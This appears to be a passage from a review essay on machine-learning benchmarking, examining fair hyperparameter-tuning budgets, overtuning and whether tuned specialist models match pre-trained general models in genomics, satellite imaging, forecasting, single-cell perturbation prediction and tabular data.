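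The Netflix Prize, a public contest on similar data, shows how long it can take to get a simple method right. Between 2007 and the contest's end in 2009, the error for basic matrix factorisation fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. This 0.011 improvement in one method was slightly larger than the contest leaders' progress with all methods combined between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Contestants had a reason to keep improving old methods because the prize depended only on the error, a reason that researchers who need a publication mostly lack. Rendle and colleagues add that the newer MovieLens methods might also improve with better tuning, so their study doesn't prove that the old methods are the best possible.

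In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much tuning results depend on the person doing the tuning. They asked 31 people to tune the same image-recognition network on the same data, with the same random seed and at most 120 minutes each. The participants could adjust 15 settings and saw the validation accuracy after each attempt. Those with more months of deep learning experience tended to reach higher final accuracy (rank correlation 0.60) and needed fewer attempts.

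Much of that correlation probably comes from the eight participants with no experience, and a research team would rarely put a complete novice in charge of a baseline. Accuracy differed by up to five percentage points even among experts, which is the more relevant finding. A few points of this could be noise, because the test set had only 500 images. But the experiment also leaves out the special knowledge that inventors have of their own method, because participants didn't know the network's design or the name of the dataset. All participants who started from the default values ended above 50% accuracy, while the average over 320 random settings was 41.8%.

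### What to hold equal

*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick, Coakley and colleagues, 2023) defines a fair comparison as one that gives every model the same resources, including tuning and computing. Researchers can measure those resources in several ways, and different measures tend to favor different models.

| Held equal | Still unequal | Tends to favour |
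|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | time per trial, size of the search space | the slower model |
| Hours on the same machine | how well each program uses that machine | the faster model |
| Computing, without pre-training | computing already spent on the general model | the general model |
| Computing, with pre-training | number of tasks that share the cost | the specialist, if there are few tasks |
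| Human attention | experience with each method | the method that the team knows best |

Equal trial counts don't guarantee equal tuning, although they are easy to report and check. Two models rarely have the same number of settings, and 50 trials cover a space of two settings far better than a space of ten. Dodge and colleagues point out that a well-known method also benefits from years of other people's experience, which has already narrowed its search space to sensible values. A tuning budget can't account for that past effort. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) recommends equal budgets for all methods, with search spaces that at least contain the existing default values.

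Equal tuning time suits a user with a deadline. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues gave each model up to six hours per search on most of their datasets, and up to two hours per fold on those they cross-validated. They describe these limits as "equal wall-clock allowances, not equally exhaustive searches", since a slow model tries fewer settings in the same time. A time limit that covered only training would make the general model TabICLv2 look faster than LightGBM. In their final runs, TabICLv2 took a median of 1.4 seconds per 1,000 rows to fit and 24 seconds to predict, whereas LightGBM took 6.2 seconds to fit and 0.02 to predict.

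Tuning takes up most of the time in a thorough comparison. About 95% of the 5,334 hours that Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues logged went into tuning and refitting the chosen models. When they included this time in each model's training time, default runs became more attractive. Without tuning, LightGBM and the general model RealTabPFNv2.5 both achieved good accuracy in little time. Tuned RealTabPFNv2.5 had the highest rating overall but took longer.

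A laboratory that is deciding whether to build a general model has to count pre-training, but it can spread the cost over all the tasks that the model will serve. If pre-training costs P hours of computing, tuning a specialist costs s hours per task, and applying the general model costs g hours per task, the general model saves computing once the number of tasks exceeds

P / (s − g)

Suppose pre-training takes 100,000 hours of computing, and each task then takes 210 hours with a specialist model or 10 with the general model. The general model saves 200 hours per task, so it breaks even after 500 tasks. Testing it on 50 datasets would not save enough computing to justify pre-training, although use by thousands of people later might.

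Anand and colleagues recommend equal human attention, which comes closest to the ordinary meaning of a fair test but is also the hardest to verify. Gundersen and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers at two leading conferences had tuned about 45% of hyperparameters by hand, and hand-tuning leaves no trial count unless someone keeps a log. A team can reduce the problem by running the same automatic search on every model and making no manual changes after seeing the results. The team must still choose the search space, and the inventors of each method are the best people to ask about it.

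No single tuning budget will satisfy everyone, so it helps to report several. Eimer and colleagues suggest comparing a new tuning program with random search given 2, 4 or 10 times the resources. The same design works for general models. In the earlier example with 500 test molecules, the general model took one minute and each run of the specialist took ten seconds. The researcher would report the specialist's score after 6, 12, 24 and 60 settings, so readers could see how much extra time the specialist needs to catch up, if it ever does.

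### Tuning the general model

Fine-tuning a general model also involves choosing a learning rate, a number of passes through the data and often a random seed. The team that built the model may explore these choices at length, while a rival team may fine-tune it with the same settings on every dataset.

Fine-tuning BERT, an early general language model, on a small dataset gives quite different results from one random start to the next. According to Dodge and colleagues, a later team trying to match BERT's published results reported the best of 20 or even 100 random starts. A specialist model with a single run, or with one start for each setting, has fewer chances of getting a good result by luck.

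The selection is a more serious problem when it uses the same data on which the paper reports its results. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives the example of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. RoBERTa's developers kept the version that scored best on a language benchmark's validation data and reported results on the same data. Reusing the validation data this way is tempting because the benchmark's organisers withhold the labels for the real test set.

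Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of choosing settings on test data. They trained 36,000 models, covering 40 pairs of architecture and dataset (eight architectures on each of five datasets), and allowed 30 settings per search. For the three language datasets, they used pre-trained models and searched over the fine-tuning settings. When they chose one model's settings on test data and its rivals' on validation data, that model moved up in the ranking in 18 of the 40 cases. When they chose every model's settings on test data, only two models changed places. The gain from choosing on test data was 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points on the smallest language dataset, which has about 2,800 examples, but at most 0.2 points on a set of 60,000 images.

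A general model whose recipe was selected on test data can gain a point or two over a properly tuned specialist on a small dataset, which is as large as many published leads. Specialists can also gain this advantage. Fregonara and colleagues cite work in which a single model, deliberately tuned on test data, reached the top ranks of drug-property leaderboards. The TxGemma paper took many of its specialist scores from leaderboards of this kind.

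Tuning the general model too little is as common a risk as over-tuning. In the experiment with ELMo, fine-tuning overtook frozen features only at large budgets, so a short search would have understated what the pre-trained model could do. In TabArena, tuning and ensembling added almost 100 Elo points to TabPFNv2. A paper that tunes its specialists over 200 settings but runs a rival's general model once also makes an unequal comparison, even if its authors feel they have been generous to the baselines.

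### When more tuning makes the baseline worse

The formula for the best of n describes the validation score. Adding trials never lowers the best validation score, but it can lower the test score of the chosen setting. Suppose 200 settings all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and the validation set has 500 molecules. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 0.018, and if the errors were independent, the best of the 200 would score about 0.85 on the validation set. In practice the excess is smaller, because most settings get the same hard molecules wrong. Picking the luckiest of several equally good settings doesn't harm the final model, but the search can also replace a good setting with a worse one that happened to do well on those 500 molecules.

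A tuning search often has more chances to get a good validation score by luck than it has trials. *GeNeX* (2026) counts each saved version of a network as another look at the validation data. A search over 200 settings that checks the score 50 times during each run looks at that data 10,000 times, and choosing the members of an ensemble adds more looks.

Tetko, van Deursen and Godin argue in *Be aware of overfitting by hyperparameter optimization!* (2024) that heavy tuning was largely wasted in a study of solubility, the amount of a substance that dissolves in water. The original team had tuned two kinds of graph neural network on seven datasets. One round of calculations for one of them took about two weeks on a cluster with 4,800 graphics processors. Tetko and colleagues ran the same two methods with preset values, using about a ten-thousandth of the computing. On the uncleaned datasets,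 the preset runs had the lower error in five of twelve comparisons and the tuned runs in six, with one tie.

Tetko and colleagues conclude that tuning gave a significantly lower error in only one of the twelve. The count appears to be higher in their own table, where one method's error on the OCHEM dataset was 0.55 when tuned and 0.63 with preset settings, with margins of error of only 0.01 to 0.02. But that dataset contained many duplicate records, and some may have ended up in both the training and test sets of the original study. On the cleaned version, scored the same way for both teams, the two approaches tied at 0.64. The tuned runs kept a clear lead on only one cleaned dataset, and for only one method.

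The study is good evidence that tuning can use a huge amount of computing and improve results very little. It is weaker evidence that tuning did harm, because the two teams also used different software and data splits, and the original team averaged eight models for each prediction. The developers had chosen the preset settings years earlier on ten other datasets, so these were learned defaults of the kind that Holzmüller and colleagues studied.

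Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured the harm directly from the logs of seven large studies. During a search, the current choice is whichever setting has the best validation score so far. They define overtuning as the test error of the latest choice minus the lowest test error of any choice up to that point. To compare datasets, they divide it by the largest improvement over the starting setting that the search had reached:

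relative overtuning = (error of latest choice − lowest error of any choice so far) / (error of starting setting − lowest error of any choice so far)

If tuning first lowers the test error from 0.20 to 0.15, but the final setting has an error of 0.17, then relative overtuning is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. This means that 40% of the earlier improvement was lost. A value above 1 means that the final model is worse than the starting one.

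About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and about 10% had a value above 1. These shares exclude the nearly two-fifths of all searches in which tuning never improved the test score by more than 0.001. Tuning therefore helps or makes little difference for most baselines, but in a paper with dozens of datasets, the tuned specialist will probably be worse than the default one on a few.

In a set of 14,400 searches with 500 settings each, Schneider and colleagues found that overtuning was more likely with 500 rows of data than with 5,000, and with flexible models such as CatBoost than with an elastic net. Longer searches also made it more likely, though the effect levelled off.

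The best-supported remedy for overtuning is a more reliable validation score. The score from a single validation set is noisy, and cross-validation reduces the noise by averaging scores over several folds (TabArena uses eight). Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, with different divisions each time, cut the odds of overtuning by almost 40% compared with a single validation set. It also requires 25 training runs per setting, so a team with a fixed number of hours can try far fewer settings. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar benefit when selecting short lists of settings for tuning to try. Redrawing the validation data 16 times recovered 60 to 84% of what the selection lost by relying on a single split and a single reference.

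Other remedies have mixed results. Using a different validation split for each setting helped in some of the searches that Schneider and colleagues examined but made things slightly worse overall. Stopping the search early had a small effect. Reserving separate data for the final choice can make things worse because it leaves less data for everything else. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) says overtuning has no commonly agreed solution.

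Tetko and colleagues recommend nested validation, which repeats the whole tuning process inside each training part and tests the result on data that process never used. This keeps tuning from inflating the reported score, but the search can still choose a poor setting. On a dataset of a few hundred rows, a general model that needs no tuning avoids that risk, which is a real advantage and may explain part of its lead. A paper can show how large that part is by reporting the task-specific model's default score next to its tuned one.

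## Where did well-tuned specialists erase the general model's lead?

Specialists erased the general models' lead most clearly in genomics, where automatically designed networks beat every pre-trained model on average score. In satellite imaging and forecasting, similar efforts closed most of the gap, but the best general model stayed slightly ahead. In cell biology, general models lost to rules with almost nothing to tune, although a general model released in December 2026 has beaten one of those rules.

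The first three results come from Xu and colleagues. They noticed that many papers introducing a general model for a specialised field compared it only with other general models, which they called a "comparison echo chamber". They looked for fields with several large pre-trained models, an agreed set of test tasks and practical demand, and chose genomics (18 tasks), satellite imaging (nine) and forecasting (28). Their standard for success was BERT, which beat models trained from scratch by so much that language researchers made fine-tuning their default approach.

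### How DASHA builds a specialist

An expert normally designs a specialist by trying out ideas over a long period. That was impractical for more than fifty tasks, so Xu and colleagues automated the work. Their program, DASHA, starts from a standard convolutional network and adjusts two properties of each layer. The kernel size, k, is the number of positions that a pattern detector reads at once. The dilation rate, d, is the spacing between those positions. Together they determine how far the detector reaches:

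span = 1 + (k − 1) × d

With a dilation rate of 3, a detector that reads five DNA letters takes every third letter, so it spans 13 letters instead of five without adding weights. The best span depends on the length of the patterns that matter for the task, and that length differs between, for example, splice sites and histone marks.

DASHA works in five steps:

1. It takes one or more standard networks as starting points. Xu and colleagues used a Wide ResNet and a U-Net for DNA, and a Wide ResNet alone for satellite images.
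2. For each network, a search program called DASH picks a kernel size and a dilation rate for every layer. The candidate designs share weights during the search, so it takes less time than training one network from scratch.
3. A second program, ASHA, tries 200 combinations of learning rate, momentum, random seed and two settings that limit overfitting. It starts with short training runs, drops roughly the worse half, and trains the survivors for longer, up to 20 passes through the data.
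4. DASHA trains each network with its best combination for 200 passes and keeps the version with the best validation score.
5. It compares the finished networks on validation data and runs only the winner on the test set.

To check that the search results depended on the data and not just on chance, Xu and colleagues ran the search 15 times on each of three small DNA datasets, and the resulting designs clustered by dataset. The researchers regard DASHA's scores as a lower bound on what specialists can do, because a human designer might find a better design. However, DASHA also tunes the random seed, so its scores can benefit from a lucky start.

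### Genomics: two ordinary networks were almost enough

DASHA averages 0.761 on the 18 DNA tasks. The general model with the highest average score, 0.725, is Caduceus-PH, a small network of 1.9 million weights pre-trained on 35 billion DNA letters. DASHA beats it on 12 of the 18 tasks, and about two-thirds of DASHA's lead in average score comes from three histone marks. DASHA's lead in average rank is much smaller, as the earlier comparison with NT showed.

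The per-task scores also show how much of this result required any search. For each task, the fourth row below gives the better score of the two standard networks in the rows above it.

| Model | Pre-trained | Splice sites (3 tasks) | Histone marks (10 tasks) | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caduceus-PH | yes | 0.942 | 0.635 | 0.725 |
| Wide ResNet | no | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.694 |
| U-Net | no | 0.960 | 0.565 | 0.680 |
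| Better of the two on each task | no | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.741 |
| DASHA | no | 0.978 | 0.694 | 0.761 |

On the histone family, an ordinary Wide ResNet already beats every general model in the results table. But it scores only 0.457 on the three-way splice task, where the U-Net scores 0.955. The U-Net scores only 0.292 on H3K4me3, where the Wide ResNet scores 0.660. Comparing Caduceus-PH with just one of these networks would therefore have favored the general model. Choosing the better of the two for each task is enough to reverse that result, and DASHA's search and tuning add another 0.02.

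The 0.741 figure is slightly optimistic because it comes from picking the network by test score. But the most important gaps are so wide that picking by validation score would almost certainly lead to the same choices.

Xu and colleagues separately compared DASHA with GENA-LM using one metric, Matthews correlation, on all 18 tasks. DASHA scored 0.755 and GENA-LM scored 0.707, so mixing metrics doesn't explain DASHA's success either.

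Whether DASHA takes less effort depends on which pre-trained model it is compared with. Developing and tuning DASHA took 1.82 hours on a graphics processor, and the final training took 0.36. Caduceus-PH needed 0.40 hours for tuning and 0.10 for fine-tuning, less than a quarter of DASHA's total. A user who can download Caduceus-PH therefore gets a somewhat lower average score for much less computing. Xu and colleagues estimate 2.8 hours of tuning for the larger NT, so DASHA takes less computing than NT and scores higher on average.

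### Satellite images: the general models stay ahead

DASHA averages 77.85 on the nine satellite tasks, about a point below DOFA-Large, and ranks fourth of 15 models, behind CROMA-Large and both sizes of DOFA. Ordinary networks are much weaker here than in genomics. The Wide ResNet averages 73.97 and the U-Net 75.73, both below every general model. The design search and tuning therefore helped the specialist far more here than in genomics, adding almost four points to the Wide ResNet's average. Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks trail in this field because developers of satellite models already compare their models with them, so a model that lost to one would be unlikely to be published.

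The general models' lead of about one point is hard to interpret because their final versions were selected differently from DASHA's. Xu and colleagues followed earlier satellite papers, which use no validation set when fine-tuning a general model, so they seem to have chosen among four learning rates using the same data as the reported score. DASHA's final version was selected on separate validation data. This difference may account for part of the general models' lead, since five of the nine tasks have only about 1,000 test images.

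Other features of the comparison held the general models back. Satellites record light in many colour bands, and CROMA requires exactly 12. When a dataset had fewer, Xu and colleagues filled the missing bands with zeros. One task, on the causes of forest loss, has six bands, so half of CROMA's input was zeros. Leaving out that task and another with only three bands raises CROMA-Large's lead over DASHA from 0.18 points to 1.06. The re-runs described earlier also scored below published results, so the general models may be capable of more.

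The tuning was unequal by both of the usual measures, the number of settings tried and computing time. DASHA was tuned over 200 training settings and each general model over only four, but the general models used more computing. DOFA-Large took 75 hours, compared with 29 for DASHA's development and tuning.

Some evidence also suggests that the general models are learning from their pre-training. In each of the three families that came in two sizes, the larger version scored higher, which was not consistently true in genomics. But a Swin Transformer pre-trained on ordinary photographs averaged 76.69, close to several models pre-trained on satellite images. Some of the benefit may come from pre-training on images of any kind, or from the design of these networks.

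### Forecasting: five steps of history or 512

DASHA was not competitive in forecasting, so Xu and colleagues went back to one of the oldest methods in the field. Linear auto-regression, or AR, predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of its last L values:

next value = a₀ + a₁ × (latest value) + a₂ × (value before that) + … + a_L × (value L steps back)

L is the look-back. With a look-back of 512, the model has 513 weights. The usual way to forecast further ahead is to feed each prediction back in as if it were a measurement.

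Their automated version, Auto-AR, makes only two choices before it fits the weights. A statistical test first decides whether to predict the values themselves or the changes from one step to the next, which helps when a series drifts. It chose changes on every dataset. The program then picks the maximum look-back by the Bayesian information criterion, which for p weights and n data points is

BIC = p × log(n) − 2 × log(likelihood)

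A lower value is better. Each additional past step improves the fit, which raises the likelihood, but also adds a weight, which raises the first term. Searching further stops being worthwhile when the better fit no longer offsets the increase in the first term. Finally, the program fits the weights on a graphics processor, using one set for all channels of a dataset.

The 28 tasks come from seven datasets, each with four forecast lengths from 96 to 720 steps. The datasets cover electricity use, road traffic, weather and electrical transformer temperatures.

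| Method | Weights | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-ARIMA, look-back of about 5 | about 10 | 0.896 |
| TimesFM, general model without fine-tuning | 200 million | 0.574 |
| DLinear, the usual linear baseline | 700,000 | 0.567 |
| AR, look-back of 512, untuned | 513 | 0.556 |
| Auto-AR | 513 | 0.551 |
| MOMENT, general model | 385 million | 0.550 |
| TTM, the best general model | 5 million | 0.538 |

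Auto-ARIMA is a standard program that combines AR with a component based on past forecast errors. It chooses its own look-back, but most versions limit it to about five steps by default. Researchers considered Auto-ARIMA the stronger baseline because of the extra component and automatic look-back, but TTM's error is 40% lower than Auto-ARIMA's and only 2.4% lower than Auto-AR's.

Nearly all of the difference between the two baselines comes from the range of look-back values that the program may consider. Moving from Auto-ARIMA to untuned AR reduces the error by 0.340, and tuning AR reduces it by another 0.005. The first step doesn't fully isolate the effect of look-back, because the two methods also differ in other ways, such as the second component. Running AR with a limit of five steps would separate the causes.

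The data from two electrical transformers make look-back the most likely explanation. Each transformer was recorded both hourly and every 15 minutes. Five steps cover five hours in the hourly series and little more than one hour in the 15-minute series, so neither reaches the same time on the previous day. A look-back of 512 steps covers about three weeks of hourly data or five days of 15-minute data. At the shortest forecast length, Auto-ARIMA's squared error on the first transformer is 1.8 times AR's in the hourly series (0.646 to 0.358) and 3.8 times in the 15-minute series (1.131 to 0.299). The second transformer shows smaller differences in the same direction.

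Auto-AR, a careful linear baseline, reduced TTM's lead from large to small, but the lead that remains is fairly consistent. TTM beats Auto-AR on 11 of the 16 transformer tasks, and its average rank over all 28 tasks is 2.21, versus 5.45 for Auto-AR. For many users, the difference in accuracy would hardly matter compared with the difference in computing time, as the whole Auto-AR procedure took 0.2 hours and a single fine-tuning of TTM took 0.71.

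Xu and colleagues left several general models out of the main table. They excluded Time-LLM because they could not reproduce its results. On one transformer task, they measured a squared error of 0.405, while the original paper reported 0.362. Auto-AR's error on that task is 0.357, so it would have beaten Time-LLM even with the published figure.

Toto, a closed model when it was tested, is a stronger competitor to Auto-AR. On the six datasets with results for both, Toto's average error is 0.505 and Auto-AR's is 0.534. The lead comes entirely from one electricity transformer series, ETTh2, where Toto's squared error at the shortest length is 0.093 and every other method's is above 0.26. Without that series, both average about 0.525. A tie is still impressive for Toto, because Auto-AR was trained on each of these datasets and Toto on none of them.

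A fairer test for a model of that kind gives the baseline no training data either. Xu and colleagues cut the 512 steps of history that every model receives into overlapping pieces and fitted Auto-AR to those alone. On the first transformer's 15-minute series, this version had a squared error of 0.348 at 96 steps ahead, better than three of the four general models. At 720 steps, its error was 0.854, while the general models' errors ranged from 0.463 to 0.591. When only a short history is available, pre-training appears to help a great deal with distant forecasts and much less with near ones.

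### With one-fifth of the training data

Developers often argue that a general model is most useful when labelled data are scarce, but most of the benchmarks above have plenty. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for some of the leading models, using 20% of the training data.

| Field | Model | All training data | One-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (score) | DASHA | 0.761 | 0.595 |
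| | Caduceus-PH | 0.725 | 0.610 |
| | HyenaDNA-1K | 0.708 | 0.516 |
| | NT | 0.700 | 0.656 |
| Satellite images (accuracy) | DASHA | 77.85 | 71.49 |
| | DOFA-Large | 78.80 | 74.26 |
| | CROMA-Large | 78.03 | 73.13 |
| Forecasting (error) | Auto-AR | 0.551 | 0.559 |
| | TTM | 0.538 | 0.549 |
| | MOMENT | 0.550 | 0.594 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the specialists remain competitive. That is fair for forecasting, where a model with 513 weights needs little data and Auto-AR pulls well ahead of MOMENT. But it somewhat overstates the specialists' performance in genomics, where DASHA led NT by 0.061 with all the data and trails it by 0.061 with one-fifth of the data. In satellite imaging, DOFA-Large's lead nearly triples, to 2.77 points.

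Cutting the genomics training data to one-fifth still leaves about 1,100 to 10,700 sequences per task, so the specialist's win in genomics depends on having more labels than many laboratories could collect. Pre-training alone doesn't guarantee robustness to this cut, since the pre-trained HyenaDNA-1K lost more performance than DASHA did. NT, which lost the least, has about 300 times as many weights as HyenaDNA-1K and was pre-trained on over 50 times as much DNA, but the experiment can't show which of these differences helped.

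### Newer models and other tests

The general models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and later results are mixed. ConvNova, the strongest specialist in Karpinsky and colleagues' DNA experiments, trailed DNABERT-2 by 5.6 points, but DASHA beat the same general model by 8.1 points on the 18 tasks that Xu and colleagues used. The studies used different tasks and specialists. Running DASHA on the other 28 datasets would show which difference matters more.

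In forecasting, Chronos-2's clear lead on the 100 tasks of fev-bench is stronger evidence for general models than a narrow win on seven old datasets. The natural next test is to run Auto-AR on the same tasks, since the Auto-ARIMA example shows how much the comparison can depend on which classical method is chosen as the specialist.

In *Foundation versus Task-Specific Models for Environmental Time-Series Prediction*, von Blohn, Mahecha and Peters (2026) still described the benefit of pre-training for environmental data as unclear. They set out to compare fine-tuned general models with networks trained from scratch at predicting how vegetation responds to environmental change.

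Careful training does not always enable specialists to match a pre-trained model. In the microscope-image experiments of *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, even the smallest pre-trained network beat the strongest one trained from scratch.

The comparisons also cover only prediction, while Xu and colleagues point out that biologists often use DNA models for exploratory research. A biologist who wants to know which parts of a sequence a model treats as important gains nothing from a specialist that is more accurate on histone marks but was never trained on the rest of the genome.

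### Predicting the effect of a gene: rules with nothing to tune

The cells of a body carry mostly the same genes but use them to different degrees. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures this by counting the RNA copies of each gene in each cell. In a perturbation experiment, biologists turn one or two genes up or down and record how all the others respond. A model that predicted these responses could replace many experiments, and several teams have pre-trained general models on millions of cells partly for this purpose.

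Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these models: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. They added GEARS and CPA, two deep networks built for perturbation data. The first test used an experiment that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single activations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The baseline was a sum:

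prediction for A and B together = measured with A + measured with B − measured in untreated cells

Suppose a gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 after activating A and 4.5 after activating B. The prediction for activating both is 5.5. The rule has no settings and uses none of the data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially higher errors over five random splits.

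By design, the additive rule can't predict interactions, in which a pair's effect differs from the sum of its members' separate effects. Biologists would most like to find these interactions, and the experiment contained 5,035 of them among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ranked each model's predicted interactions, and none of the models did better than a rule that always predicts untreated cells. That rule flags an interaction wherever the sum is a large change, which makes sense because most real interactions weaken the expected effect.

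The second test asked for the effect of a gene that the model had never seen perturbed. One baseline was simply the average over all perturbations in the training data. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y contains the measured activity of every gene under every perturbation, and b is each gene's average. G and P represent each measured gene and each perturbed gene, respectively, with ten numbers. Fitting finds the matrix W that connects G and P. On three datasets, no deep model consistently beat either baseline.

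Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then used the linear model to test whether the general models had learned anything useful. They replaced G with the descriptions of genes that scGPT and scFoundation had learned in pre-training. The resulting predictions beat the average but did not consistently beat the linear model built from the training data alone. A version that took P from perturbation experiments on a different type of cell, itself a simple kind of pre-training, did consistently beat that model. These results are evidence against pre-training on atlases of undisturbed cells, at least for this task, and evidence for pre-training on perturbations.

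The deep models had little tuning. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran them at default settings where possible and limited fine-tuning to three days, which allowed scFoundation five passes through the data. They asked the original developers to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the team kept its first version. Better settings might help, but for most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction whichever gene had been perturbed, and modestly better tuning seems unlikely to fix that.

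The general models' original papers reported wins because they used weak baselines. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in the scGPT paper seems to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation. CPA, another baseline in these papers, was not designed to predict the effects of unseen perturbations.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working at Pfizer, also found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the best deep models. *Systema* compared two kinds of average with CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets and found that the averages and the models performed about equally well.

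### Is the metric to blame?

An average over all perturbations contains no information about any particular one, so its good scores may come from a fault in the scoring. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) traced the fault to two common metrics.

The first measure is the correlation between the true and the predicted change from untreated cells. Suppose an experiment measures 1,000 genes, and every perturbation raises the same 100 by one unit, perhaps because any disturbance stresses the cell. Each perturbation also raises five genes of its own by one unit. The average across perturbations predicts the 100 shared genes correctly and misses the five specific ones, yet its correlation with the truth is 0.97. In 10,000 simulated datasets, Mejia and colleagues found that the average scored better the more the untreated cells differed from the perturbed ones.

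The second is ordinary squared error. Few genes respond to a given perturbation, so a prediction of no response is still right for nearly every gene.

Their replacement measures each gene's change Δ from the average of all perturbed cells, instead of from untreated ones. It also gives each gene a weight w, which is larger for genes that respond distinctively to the perturbation in question. The weights add up to one, and the score is

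R² = 1 − (sum of w × (Δ − predicted Δ)²) / (sum of w × (Δ − mean Δ)²)

where "mean Δ" is the weighted mean over genes. Predicting the average makes every predicted Δ zero. The numerator is then the denominator plus (mean Δ)², so the score can't be above zero. To set a realistic maximum, Mejia and colleagues split the cells from each perturbation in half and used one half to predict the other.

The choice of metric can therefore determine whether an average looks competitive. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports the same effect in a drug experiment with chemicals the models had not been trained on. It also cites a follow-up study by Miller and colleagues that confirmed the effect on 14 datasets with 13 metrics.

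This objection is strong against the average, but it does much less to defend the general models that lost. A model that predicts the same response to every perturbation also gets no credit under the new score. The objection does not rule out the additive rule, whose prediction differs for every pair. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also got the same overall result for pairs when they scored only the genes that changed most, although these genes were chosen for differing from untreated cells and may include many of the shared ones.

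Mejia and colleagues also retrained GEARS to minimise their weighted error, and its predictions became more varied and more accurate. This suggests that some deep models did badly because their developers had trained them on the wrong objective. However, GEARS is not a general model, so the experiment doesn't show that scGPT or scFoundation would improve too. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer benchmarks with metrics on which general models perform better, and concludes that the question is still open.

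The metric dispute concerns perturbations, but simple methods have also done well on other single-cell tasks. *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) found that simple linear descriptions of gene activity beat general models, even on cell types and organisms absent from the training data. One would expect broad pre-training to help most with new organisms, so that result is harder to dismiss as a product of plentiful labels.

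### A general model that beats the average

In December 2026, Google DeepMind introduced CellGemma, a language model for predicting how cells respond to drugs, genetic changes and immune signals. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) describe training it on more than 564 million cell profiles and then fine-tuning it on 15,905 perturbations. They compared it with eight other methods in 32 settings, each of which tested predictions for something held back, such as a drug, a gene or a cell type.

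The score was a correlation based on the genes whose activity changed, expressed as a percentage of the highest correlation possible given the experiments' noise. CellGemma reached 49%, the average response 33%, and the best earlier model that covered the full range of perturbations 31%. CellGemma is the first of these broad models to beat the average, which was still ahead of that earlier model in late 2026. CellGemma also beat the average in each of the 32 settings, so its lead didn't come from just a few datasets.

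CellGemma accounts for the baseline's success by learning only how each response deviates from the average, which already captures the shared response. Its fine-tuning data also fit the earlier finding that perturbation experiments are more useful for this task than atlases of undisturbed cells. The reported scores don't separate the contributions of the design, the fine-tuning data and the 564 million profiles, so it's unclear how much the general pre-training added.

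The team also used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can recognise. In the laboratory, some of the compounds they tested did this and made the immune cells kill more of the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. This is useful evidence that the predictions have practical value, but the experiment did not compare CellGemma with simpler methods, which might have picked out some of the same compounds.

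The main comparison leaves out the additive rule that beat seven deep models in 2025. CellGemma was tested on the same experiment with pairs of genes. When both genes had appeared in training, its correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.53 for the average. The additive rule can make predictions in that setting and needs no training, so comparing CellGemma with it would be easy to run and a much harder test.

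## Where does the general model still win, and what else could explain the win?

General models have their clearest lead on tables of data, at least those with up to about 100,000 rows and a random split. When the TabArena benchmark opened in 2025, its top entry was a specialist, the neural network RealMLP with tuning and ensembling. In May 2026, Prior Labs released TabPFN-3, a general model trained only on artificial tables. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single pass through this network beat every other model on TabArena, including the tuned and ensembled specialists, by a significant margin.

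Newer general models soon overtook TabPFN-3. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a competing general model, reproduces the full standings from October 2026. The table shows a selection, with error bars in brackets. All the general models ran at default settings, while the two specialists were tuned and ensembled. BeyondArena is a newer benchmark with harder data.

| Model | Kind | TabArena (51 datasets) | BeyondArena (142 datasets) |
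|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | general model | 1957 (1858–2118) | 1429 (1386–1472) |
| LimiX-2 | general model | 1948 (1865–2076) | 1289 (1243–1340) |
| TabPFN-3.5 | general model | 1859 (1794–1961) | 1377 (1342–1417) |
| TabFM | general model | 1781 (1683–1883) | 1274 (1238–1314) |
| TabPFN-3 | general model | 1626 (1581–1687) | 1233 (1207–1263) |
| RealMLP | neural network | 1476 (1435–1519) | 1225 (1204–1252) |
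| LightGBM | trees | 1411 (1384–1437) | 1150 (1127–1177) |

A rating of 1000 is assigned to a default random forest on TabArena and to default XGBoost on BeyondArena, so only the gaps within a column are meaningful. Ratings from different dates aren't comparable either. RealMLP had 1569 points when TabArena opened, and its rating has probably fallen because it is now compared with many stronger models.

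RealMLP is still the best specialist on TabArena, but it ranks 21st of 99 entries, behind 20 general models. TabPFN-3.5 leads it by 384 Elo points, which implies that TabPFN-3.5 should win about 90% of their contests. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the error bars are far apart. Poor tuning is also unlikely because RealMLP's rating already includes a search over 200 settings and an ensemble.

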